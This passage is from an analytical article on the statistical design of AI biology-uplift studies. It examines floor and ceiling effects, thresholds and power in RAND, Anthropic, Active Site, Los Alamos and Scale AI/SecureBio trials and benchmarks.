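| Attack plans, models of 2023 | 4 teams without AI, 8 with | 3.52 on a scale of 1 to 9 | 3.30 | None satisfactory |
| Acquisition plans, Claude Sonnet 4 | 8–10 people per group | 25% | 42% | All participants had critical failures |
| Acquisition plans, Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 people per group | 25% | 63% | All participants had critical failures |

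RAND's control teams scored about 32 percent of the way up its 1-to-9 scale, similar to the 25 percent of marks that Anthropic's control group earned. A gain of 38 percentage points, like the one with Opus 4, would be about three points on RAND's scale, and even 12 teams would almost certainly have been enough to detect it. Percentages from different rubrics are not strictly comparable, but the low baseline alone does not explain why RAND detected no uplift.

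Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls its results an important update to the earlier null finding and attributes the change to better models. Better models probably explain much of the change, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards, which had got in the way of RAND's teams, and used different tasks, time limits and marking criteria. The same post mentions a 2024 laboratory pilot in which Anthropic saw no uplift among eight people. All of them did well on the basic procedures, with or without Claude, so a ceiling effect may have hidden any benefit.

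### Why scores can move when nobody succeeds

The average score in the acquisition trial rose from 25 to 63 percent, even though every participant made at least one critical error. This can happen because a rubric score combines many criteria of different difficulty, each with its own S-shaped curve. The total changes as long as participants are on the steep part of the curve for some of the criteria.

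Suppose the three faults from the invented programming trial were three criteria in one rubric, each worth a third of the marks. People without the assistant would score 46 percent on average, and people with it 54 percent. Nearly all of the gain comes from the middling fault, where the gap was 20 points, and averaging in the other two faults reduces the overall gap to 8 points. Partial credit therefore makes it less important to get the difficulty exactly right, but the difference is smaller than on a single well-matched task.

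Anthropic's virology protocol trials, in which biologists with PhD-level training write a complete laboratory procedure, also count critical failures. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the rubric has 96 points and 18 critical-failure gates. Failing any one gate would make the whole procedure fail.

Counting the gates that people fail is more informative than asking whether they pass all 18. If the gates were equally difficult and independent, a person who failed an average of 4.5 would have a 75 percent chance of passing each gate and a chance of about 1 in 180 (0.75 to the 18th power) of passing all of them. The last column of the table applies this calculation to the results with three models. The failure counts for the two Opus models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and the group sizes come from the later Mythos Preview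 card.

| AI model | People without AI / with AI | Days allowed | Average critical failures with AI | Calculated chance of a flawless protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 / 10 | 4 | 5.6 | 1 in 820 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 / 10 | 3 | 6.6 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 / 12 | 3 | 4.3 | 1 in 140 |

In an earlier round with Claude Opus 4, the average was 8.4 failures, for which the same calculation gives about a 1 in 80,000 chance of a flawless protocol. From Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, the number of failures roughly halved and the calculated chance rose several hundredfold. A trial that recorded only flawless protocols would probably have found none in either round, because even at 1 in 140, a group of 12 people would produce none in more than nine trials out of ten.

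The calculation is only an illustration. Real failures are likely to cluster in the work of weaker participants, so flawless protocols would be more common for a given average number of failures. Some gates must be harder than others. If all the remaining failures came from one or two gates that the AI could not help with, the average could fall a long way without bringing anyone closer to a working protocol.

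The main objection to partial credit is that a better score on an unworkable plan may not mean any more danger. In its creative biology trial, also in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic divided 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with the model and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. The group with the model scored about twice as high on average, but the experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Before the trial, Anthropic had said that it would have to see both a significant difference between the groups and at least some full successes. Full successes stayed at the floor, so the trial did not meet the second condition.

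Requiring full successes makes sense for deciding whether a dangerous capability has arrived, but partial scores are more useful for judging how soon it might. They can do this only if the task is possible, and there is some evidence that a related task is. In another trial with Mythos Preview, people with PhD training tried to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical shortcomings. Anthropic reported that experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones, so the failures in that trial reflect the limits of the participants and their AI model, not an impossible task.

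### Comparing one model with the next

Developers often want to compare a new model with the previous one, as well as with the internet alone. On a fixed rubric, this becomes harder as scores rise. People with Opus 4 lost 37 percent of the available marks in the acquisition trial. Three successors might each halve the marks that people lose with the model before it. If the spread of scores stayed at 13 percentage points (a possible reading of Anthropic's ±13), the comparisons would look like this.

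| AI model | Score with AI | Gain over previous model | Ratio to a control score of 25% | People per group to detect the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | – | 2.5 | – |
| First imagined successor | 81.5% | 18.5 points | 3.3 | 8 |
| Second imagined successor | 90.8% | 9.3 points | 3.6 | 31 |
| Third imagined successor | 95.4% | 4.6 points | 3.8 | 124 |

Each successor removes the same share of the remaining errors, but the gain in score halves each time and the group size needed to detect it quadruples. In practice, scores would probably vary less near the top of the scale, so the groups would not need to grow quite that much. Measured as a ratio to the control group's score, progress would seem to slow almost to a stop, because the ratio can never exceed 4. With groups of 8 to 10 people, Anthropic could probably detect the first of these improvements but not the others.

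The virology trials have not reached this stage, because scores are still in the middle of the scale. Their results are hard to compare between models for a different reason: the trials allowed different amounts of time. People had two days in the Opus 4 trial, three in the Opus 4.6 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial. The average scores that Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.6 card rise in the same order, from 0.50 to 0.52 to 0.61, and critical failures fall from 8.4 to 6.6 to 5.6. The lower score with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, may therefore reflect the shorter time rather than a less helpful model.

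Anthropic warned that the different conditions might explain some of the differences. Less time makes a task harder, so changing the time limit shifts the baseline and the aided score together. A control group working under the same limit can correct for this when a study measures how much a model helps beyond internet access. The raw scores of two aided groups with different time limits don't allow a fair comparison of the models.

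Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 make a fairer comparison, since people had three days with each. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and those written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol by itself, with additional tools, and it averaged 4.0 failures over five runs. Five runs are too few to say whether the AI did better alone, but the biologists do not seem to have added much. If people mostly pass on what the AI writes, their scores will mostly measure the AI's own performance rather than how well it teaches or advises.

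Changes to the rubric can also make comparisons between models misleading. When Anthropic published the Opus 4 results, it reported a ratio of 1.53 for the earlier model Claude 3.7 Sonnet under Deloitte's updated rubric. Regrading the earlier work was the right approach, because readers could otherwise mistake a change in marking for a change in capability.

Developers face a similar problem with tests that models take without human participants. In early 2026, Anthropic wrote that its automated biology tests for the more serious of its risk thresholds were largely saturated, so it relied mainly on uplift trials and expert testers. But it does not repeat the trials for every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model it judged less capable than Mythos Preview, lists only automated evaluations under its headings for biological results.

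### Thresholds set on the same scale

For the acquisition trial, Anthropic decided that a ratio of aided to control scores of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The control group scored 25 percent, so the ratio could not exceed 4, and even a very dangerous model could not have reached the upper threshold.

Anthropic had an alternative upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it means the aided score itself, a model could have reached it with 80 percent of the marks, a ratio of only 3.2.

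The lower threshold was reachable, but a small change in the control score could determine whether a model crossed it. With a control score of 25 percent, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to an aided score of 70 percent. Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.53, below the threshold. If the control group had averaged 22 percent, the ratio would have been 2.86, above it. In a group of nine people, one participant scoring 27 points lower would have reduced the average by those 3 points.

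Anthropic said the result was close enough that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, so it released Opus 4 with them as a precaution. It also had evidence from expert testers and automated evaluations. The impossible upper threshold therefore did no obvious harm in this case, but it would matter in a process that waited for the ratio to reach 5 before acting.

The virology trial bases its threshold on the number of critical failures with AI instead of the ratio. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 out of 18 as an important signal of increasing capability. In the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, it lowered this to 1.8, explaining that the new figure better represents the obstacles people would meet when turning a complex protocol into physical work. Two months later, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is below the old threshold but well above the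 new one.

The new threshold is reasonable if the aim is to detect complete protocols. Assuming 18 equally difficult and independent gates, an average of 4.5 failures would produce about one flawless protocol in 180 attempts, and an average of 1.8 would produce about one in seven. But the old threshold was meant to signal increasing capability, and it would have done so. Replacing it leaves no marker between the current results and a level at which a fair number of people would already be writing complete protocols. Anthropic could have kept both thresholds. It did publish the change before the Mythos Preview results, and it applied strong safeguards to that model anyway.

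### Very small groups and private rubrics

The strength of these results depends partly on how much individual scores varied. In the acquisition trial, Anthropic reported scores of 25 ± 13 percent for the control group and 63 ± 13 percent for the group with Opus 4. If the ±13 is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, which includes the 2.8 threshold. If the ±13 is instead a standard error, which measures uncertainty in the average, even the evidence for a difference is borderline. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence that Opus 4 helped than that the ratio was above or below the threshold.

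The virology trial with Mythos Preview had only six people in the control group, so two unusually strong or weak participants would make up a third of it. RAND's experience suggests that this is a real concern, because Mouton and colleagues concluded that differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. They recommended more teams, closer matching of skills and a shared starting packet of information. They also proposed splitting the two broad marking categories into smaller ones, to distinguish plans that received the same score for different reasons.

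Outsiders cannot check whether the rubrics have floors or ceilings, because developers keep the tasks and marking criteria private. OpenAI withheld its tasks and most of its rubric to avoid spreading dangerous information, and Anthropic shares its full assessments only with external testing partners. The secrecy is justified, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. A score of 63 percent could mean that people met nearly all the easy criteria and almost none of the hard ones, or that they did moderately well throughout. In the first case, later models might barely raise the score until one could help with the hard criteria, while in the second, scores could rise steadily.

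Developers could resolve much of this without revealing any biology by numbering the criteria, leaving out their content, and publishing the share of people in each arm who met each one. Readers would then see which criteria everyone meets, which nobody meets, and which account for the difference between the arms.

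## Novices in a biology laboratory: a trial that ended near the floor

In the written trials, nobody carried out the plans, so a high score could not show that the writer could do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a trial of practical laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to a control arm with internet access and 77 to a treated arm that also had language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers had switched off the models' safety filters.

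Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, and the staff told them what to achieve but not how. The first task was a pipetting exercise, and the others were cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the "core sequence", and the team registered completion of all three as its main outcome before the trial began. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm they came from.

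Five people in the control arm and four in the treated arm completed the core sequence. The table shows the success rates and the odds ratios calculated from the numbers of successes. The *P* values come from one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit from the models.

| Task | Control arm | Treated arm | Odds ratio | One-sided *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.30 | 0.329 |
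| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.79 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.82 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.65 | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.65 | 0.290 |
| Core sequence (all three) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.78 | 0.759 |

### A baseline far below the plan

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size using simulations in which 18.8 percent of the control arm and 40.4 percent of the treated arm completed the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people per arm give 90 percent power. The control arm's actual completion rate was about a third of the assumed rate.

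The team's simulations overestimated how often unaided people would succeed at two of the three core tasks. They assumed success rates of 58.5 percent for cloning and 42 percent for virus production, but the actual rates were 18 and 12 percent. The assumed rate for cell culture was close, at 53 percent against an actual 55 percent, although the paper says this baseline was much higher than the team had anticipated. The team also misjudged where the models would help. It expected a gain of 27 percentage points on cloning, the one task where the treated arm did worse, and only 5 points on cell culture, where the gain was largest.

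Requiring success at every task made the floor effect worse. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, explains that the chance of completing the sequence is the product of the chances for each task, so one or two lucky participants can change the result. The same people also tended to succeed at more than one task. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, fewer than two people in the control arm would have managed both, but five did. The main outcome therefore depended heavily on how many unusually capable people happened to be in each arm.

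The team made some tasks easier once it saw how hard they were. On the second day, it introduced a looser pipetting standard for moving on to the next tasks, and it let anyone who had not met that standard by day ten move on anyway. Before anyone submitted a cloning sample, it cut the required amount of material to a fifth. After the trial, it cut the success threshold for virus production to a fifth, because the staff had given participants too little starting material to reach the original one. The team made this last change before learning who was in which arm, so it could not have deliberately favoured either arm. With the original threshold, the completion rates would have been the same or lower.

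Outside forecasters also expected more successes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the main outcome. The next table compares the planned rates and the median forecasts with what happened. Its last column gives the trial's approximate chance of finding a significant effect if each pair of figures had been correct, based on an approximation to Fisher's exact test, the test the team used.

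| Source | Control arm | Treated arm | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's simulations | 18.8% | 40.4% | 87% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 69% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 35% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | – |

The unexpectedly low completion rates that Hong and colleagues cite only partly explain the trial's low power. The virologists predicted a baseline well above the floor, but the trial would probably also have missed the effect they expected, because that effect was smaller than the odds ratio of 2.9 on which the plan depended. Active Site approached the forecasters only in August 2025, the last month of the trial, which was too late for the forecasts to change the design.

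### What the null result excludes

The 95 percent interval for the difference between the arms runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, which excludes both the 21.6-point gain in the power analysis and the 15-point gap between the forecasters' medians. Four successes among 77 people are also hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13 percent. Models from mid-2025 therefore could not bring a large share of novices through these tasks in eight weeks.

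The result is much less informative about how much the models improved people's chances. The interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, excludes the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a safety concern, but not a doubling. The interval for the odds ratio, about 0.2 to 3.0, just includes the planned 2.9. If the true baseline is even lower than the 6.6 percent observed, an odds ratio as large as planned could still add few successes.

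The control arm had five successes, so the treated arm would have needed 13 for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the observed baseline, the trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 3. These figures may be too high, since a rough calculation for Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative than the approximate tests common in power analysis, gives about 25 and 60 percent. The team would have needed about 440 people per arm to have 90 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 at that baseline.

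Parry and colleagues recorded how the forecasters interpreted the result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small revision seems right, because the trial contradicted predictions of a large effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

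The trial also had limits unrelated to the floor effect. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. They may also have used the models poorly, since 40 percent of the treated arm never uploaded an image to a model. But the heaviest users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone might not have changed the results much.

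### Cell culture, where a difference could show

The cell-culture baseline of 55.3 percent was in the responsive range, and the treated arm did 13.6 points better. The difference just missed significance (one-sided *P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 62.5 percent of the control arm and 79.7 percent of the treated arm succeeded (*P* = 0.025).

The second comparison is weaker evidence than its *P* value suggests. It leaves out 25 people because of what they did after random assignment, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. These exclusions probably did not create the gap, because they removed 12 people from the control arm and 13 from the treated arm, with two successes in each. A bigger concern is that the team tested four individual tasks in addition to the main outcome without correcting for multiple comparisons. Hong and colleagues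 argue that no correction was necessary because each task involves a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither cell-culture result would have met it.

Difficulty explains part of the contrast with the other tasks. The odds ratios for cell culture, virus production and RNA quantification are similar, at 1.79, 1.65 and 1.65, but the *P* values rise from 0.06 to 0.19 to 0.29 as the baseline falls from 55 to 12 to 7 percent. For an aid that doubled the odds, the trial had nearly 60 percent power on cell culture and about 25 percent on a task with a 7 percent baseline. Because the estimated effects are almost the same, the difference in *P* values does not show that the models helped with cell culture and not with RNA quantification.

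The models may have helped more with some tasks than with others, so difficulty alone may not explain the results. Unaided participants found cloning easier than virus production, yet the treated arm did slightly worse than the control arm at cloning. This could be chance, because the interval for the cloning odds ratio runs from about 0.35 to 1.9. But the chat records suggest that the models' advice could be the reason. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, while the models often recommended the wrong materials for cloning. The treated arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control arm but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible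 but were wrong". An easier cloning task would not have solved this problem unless it also removed the part that the models got wrong.

The pipetting result is also evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation. A baseline of 78 percent leaves reasonable room for a difference, but the odds ratio was only 1.3.

The tasks were not independent tests of the models either. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and more people did so in the treated arm (53) than in the control arm (42). Among those who qualified, 26 percent of the treated arm and 21 percent of the control arm produced the virus, which lowers the odds ratio from 1.65 to about 1.3. Part of the apparent benefit for virus production may therefore come from the earlier advantage in cell culture. Participants also chose how to divide their time, and RNA quantification became available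 only at session 23. Separating the effect of difficulty from these other differences would require randomly assigning people to an easier or a harder version of the same task.

### Progress that the success rates missed

The team looked at partial progress in several ways, some of which it had planned before it knew who was in which arm.

| Measure | When the team chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
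| One milestone per task | Registered in advance | Treated arm ahead on three of four tasks, none significantly |
| Time to success | Planned as exploratory before unblinding | Cell culture about six days faster (*P* = 0.02) |
| Share of people reaching each step | Exploratory, with no registration reported | Treated arm ahead at 21 of 22 steps |
| Ordinal model of the furthest step reached | Exploratory, with no registration reported | 81 to 96 percent probability of a benefit, depending on the task |
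| Model combining all five tasks | Post hoc | Risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Giving partial credit for milestones did little to raise results off the floor, because the milestones came so late in each task. In the control arm, 24 percent of participants reached the cloning milestone and 18 percent finished the task. For virus production, the figures were 13 and 12 percent.

In the treated arm, 14 people succeeded at the whole task, but only 10 reached the virus-production milestone. The milestone used a different measurement from the final outcome, and the team reports lowering only the threshold for success at the whole task. When Hong and colleagues later divided the task into steps, they used a much lower threshold on the milestone's measurement.

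Those steps ran from starting a task and requesting materials to full success. The treated arm was ahead at 21 of the 22, trailing only at the last step of cloning. (Active Site reports that the treated arm was ahead at 16 of 17 steps, so Active Site must have counted them differently.) The consistency is impressive, but the 22 results are not independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task was also counted at the first four, and the same 153 people appeared in every task. If a few more people in the treated arm started each task, that arm could stay ahead at most later steps without any further help from the models.

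The ordinal model uses only the furthest step each person reached in a task, so it counts each person once per task. It estimates how much the language models multiplied the odds of getting further, and it assumes that this odds ratio is the same at every step. The cloning results fit that assumption badly, because the treated arm led at every step except the last. For the task with the weakest evidence of a benefit, the ordinal model gives about a one in five chance that the language models did not help.

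The results for individual steps are the best evidence here that the success rates did not reflect some differences, because they show differences in the early parts of tasks that few people finished. They are weaker evidence about danger, because asking for the wrong materials sooner counts as progress on this scale but may not bring anyone closer to a working result.

Hong and colleagues calculated the average number of days before success within the study period, counting people who never succeeded as having used all the days. In cell culture, the average was 39 days in the control arm and 33 in the treated arm. This six-day gap combines faster successes with more frequent ones, so it does not mean that each successful person saved six days. On cloning, virus production and RNA quantification, so few people succeeded that the averages were close to the maximum in both arms. That left little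 room for a difference to show, and the differences were not significant.

To compensate for low success rates, the pooled analysis combines the five tasks in a single Bayesian model that allows for differences in individual skill and treats the AI models' effects on the various tasks as related. For a similar new task, it estimates that access to the AI models multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with an 85.5 percent probability that the ratio is above 1. For the core sequence, it estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The treated arm's better results on other tasks pull this estimate up.

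This is an improvement if the models help about equally with all the tasks, because the other tasks are then good evidence about the core sequence, and the difference between four successes and five is mostly noise. If the models are particularly bad at helping with cloning, the pooled estimate is too optimistic for any sequence that includes it. The trial data aren't enough to tell which is true, because an analysis that treated the effects as unrelated predicted held-out results almost as well as the pooled one. But allowing for individual skill improved the predictions greatly.

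Hong and colleagues also conclude that the typical benefit is unlikely to exceed a ratio of about 2.6, a limit based on only five tasks. A ratio that high is possible only on the harder tasks. The baseline success rate for cell culture was 55 percent, so no aid could raise it by a factor of more than about 1.8.

### Describing behaviour instead of seeking power

The trial cost $1.9 million and still had low power to detect a moderate effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should not seek statistical power at all, and the trial's cost and low power seem to support that argument. The paper reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure. On the first attempt, one of the five people with only the internet completed it, as did three of the five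 with ChatGPT. After second attempts, the totals were three with only the internet and four with ChatGPT.

The Los Alamos team maintains that formal tests are not useful because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure. It recommends recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage and observing how people use the AI. Observation can reveal problems that a success rate would not. In an earlier version of the pilot, for example, a model that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button.

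In Active Site's trial, the chat records showed that the models gave poor advice on cloning, which the success rates did not show, and the results for individual steps were more informative than the main outcome. But these observations are useful partly because the trial had a large control arm. By the end, people in the treated arm had become less convinced that the models helped them, and both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A purely descriptive study might have concluded that the models were useless, even though the treated arm did better at cell culture. In the Los Alamos pilot, chance alone would produce a first-attempt lead at least as large as the ChatGPT group's about one time in four.

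The Los Alamos team also advises researchers to choose a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Its own volunteers mostly succeeded without AI, although experts helped those who got stuck, and the team suggests making such tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. Unless the AI helps a great deal, following this advice can leave both arms near zero, as happened in Active Site's trial. The team's proposal to divide a procedure into independent segments would have helped Active Site more, because people who fail one segment can still attempt the next. Everyone could then have tried virus production, including those who had failed at cell culture.

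Sample size matters even when statistical power is not a goal. If a determined attacker would have only a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, the Los Alamos team suggests a treated group of about 100 people, so that the study might detect a success that occurs about once in a hundred cases. A group of 100 would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one such success, but a single success would not show that the AI had caused it.

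The closest thing to a reply to the Los Alamos paper is a post from METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, although the post does not mention the paper. The researcher who wrote it worked on the trial with Active Site and argues that the trial was worthwhile because it surprised most experts and measured how well novices perform without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. Knowing this baseline helps researchers interpret a larger effect in a later trial. The researcher recommends running such trials about every six months and says that skilled staff are harder to find than money.

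The two positions agree that nobody can run a trial like this for every new model and that large studies should help validate cheaper tests. They differ mainly on whether a large study should try to estimate the size of the effect. METR's post is more convincing here, because a government or developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how many more people could succeed with the AI, as well as how they use it. But the 6.6 percent baseline is more useful for planning the next trial than as a target for it.

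As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable hands-on trial with models released in 2026. METR's post gives a 15-point gain as an example of what a future trial might find. A repeat with the same tasks and number of participants would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of that size. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected much less, with a median prediction for the treated arm in a repeat of 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. If the control arm stayed at 6.6 percent, detecting a rise to 11 percent with 80 percent power in a two-sided test would take about 640 people per arm.

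## Eight sets of biology problems with different baselines

In the laboratory trial, the success rate without AI ranged from 7 to 78 percent across tasks, but the tasks also differed in length, materials and order. Computer-based problems avoid some of these complications. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight computer-based sets, with and without AI. The team came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.

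Ten participants with no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) answered questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI from one question to the next, so the team could compare each person's work in the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had a STEM background and could program, worked on the two sets of longer coding problems. The team randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most attempted a single problem. Time limits ran from 90 minutes to 13 hours. Everyone could search the internet, and participants in the AI condition could also use several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released by mid-2025.

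The table gives average scores. A dash marks a score that Zhang and colleagues show only in a chart or do not report.

| Task set | Format | Without AI | With AI | Model alone | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Multi-select | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Multi-select | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
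| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Multi-select | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | Single choice | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Single choice or short answer | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – |
| World Class Biology | Short answer | – | – | – | – |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | Coding | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | Coding, in six parts | 58.2% | 53.4% | Below 53.4% (average) | – |

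Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the multi-select sets, so the experts would probably have scored higher with equal time.

### Different measures, different rankings

Four of the results include both a control score and a treated score, which is enough to compare the measures of effect.

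| Task set | Difference in points | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| HPCT | 30.9 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 61.1 | 4.7 | 17.5 |
| Long-Form Virology | −4.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The Fragment task has the largest difference in points, and VCT has the largest ratio. HPCT is ahead of VCT in points but behind it in ratio and odds ratio. The odds ratios are only approximate for coding problems that may earn partial marks, because they treat average scores as success rates. The paper's introduction calls the roughly fourfold increase on HPCT the most extreme case, although VCT scores rose more than fivefold.

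VCT's ratio is large partly because its denominator, the control group's accuracy, is very small. The set had 60 questions, with two participants listed for each. If that means two people in total, there were about 60 control answers, and about three were correct. If it means two per condition, there were about 120, and about six were correct. In the first case, two more correct answers by chance would have lowered the ratio from about 5.5 to 3.3.

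The 61-point difference is also less certain than it looks. The scores on the Fragment task would fit one success among six people without AI and seven among nine with it, matching the 15 participants listed. If those were the counts, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided *P* value of 0.04, and the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to 250.

On another of the three ABC-Bench tasks, both arms scored zero. One treated participant wrote afterwards that they never felt stuck, while a control participant had to watch a whole video course to understand the basic terms. The AI may have made the problem easier to understand, but this can't be seen in the scores.

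### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). In the results section, Zhang and colleagues label the interval an odds ratio, though most readers would take the headline figure as a ratio of accuracies. They report that AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent after adjustment.

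The arithmetic supports the label. A success rate of 5 percent means odds of 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a success rate of 18 percent. The ratio of the two reported accuracies is only about 3.5, and at a 5 percent baseline the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to accuracy ratios from 2.4 to 5.3. The effect is still large, but "4.16 times more accurate" overstates it.

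A plain accuracy ratio of 4.16 is possible only if the control arm scores about 24 percent or less, because the treated arm cannot score above 100 percent. On Long-Form Virology, where the control arm scored 58.2 percent, even perfect answers from the treated arm would have produced a ratio of only 1.7. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned the fivefold threshold in Anthropic's acquisition trial on the same grounds. An odds ratio has no such limit, and an odds ratio of 4.16 on Long-Form Virology would mean a rise from 58 to 85 percent.

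Zhang and colleagues do not separately describe the model that produced the 4.16. For other yes-or-no outcomes they used logistic models that allow for differences between participants and between questions, and the phrase "after adjusting for variability" suggests they used a similar model here. If so, the 5 and 17 percent may describe accuracy on a question of typical difficulty rather than average accuracy across questions. This would explain why the adjusted control accuracy is as low as the VCT score even though the control arm did much better on several other tasks.

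The distinction can matter a great deal. Suppose a typical question has a 5 percent success rate and the log-odds vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2, so that about two thirds of the questions have success rates between 0.7 and 28 percent. An aid that multiplied the odds of success on every question by 4.16 would raise the average score from about 13 to 28 percent, a factor of about 2.1, because success rates in both arms would stay near zero on many questions.

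The mix of tasks also affects the headline result. Judging by the numbers of questions and participants, about 60 percent of all answers came from the three multi-select sets. An estimate that weights every answer equally therefore mostly reflects how AI helps with multi-select questions, which are an unusual kind.

### Guessing and the bottom of the scale

Random guessing on single-choice questions with four options gives an average score of 25 percent. This is the chance floor, and differences in ability can only show above it.

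Suppose novices know the answers to 10 percent of such questions without AI and 40 percent with it, and guess the rest. Without AI they score 10 percent plus a quarter of the remaining 90, or 32.5 percent. With AI they score 40 percent plus a quarter of the remaining 60, or 55 percent. Their knowledge increases fourfold, by 30 points, but their scores increase only 1.7-fold, by 22.5 points. Guessing also adds noise. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a trial would need 73 independent answers per arm to detect the difference, compared with 29 if nobody guessed.

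Because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, an accuracy ratio of 4.16 requires the control arm to score about 24 percent or lower. Guessing alone would score higher than that on this test, so the ratio could occur only if attractive wrong answers pulled the control arm below chance.

Multi-select questions list between four and ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true statements and no false ones. Someone who tosses a coin for each of six statements has a (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent, chance of getting the question right. With ten statements, the chance is about 0.1 percent. The control arm can therefore start very close to zero, which leaves room for a large ratio of treatment to control scores.

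The rule also magnifies improvements. If people judge 61 percent of statements correctly, and their judgments are independent, they get 0.61⁶, or about 5 percent, of six-statement questions right. At 81 percent, they get about 28 percent right. These results almost exactly match the two VCT scores. A one-third improvement in judging statements could therefore appear as a more than fivefold improvement on the test. The calculation is only an illustration, because real questions vary in length and a person who misunderstands a question will probably misjudge several of its statements.

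All-or-nothing marking hides improvement at low levels of accuracy. A novice who improves from guessing, which gets 50 percent of statements right, to 61 percent has learned something, but their score rises by less than four points.

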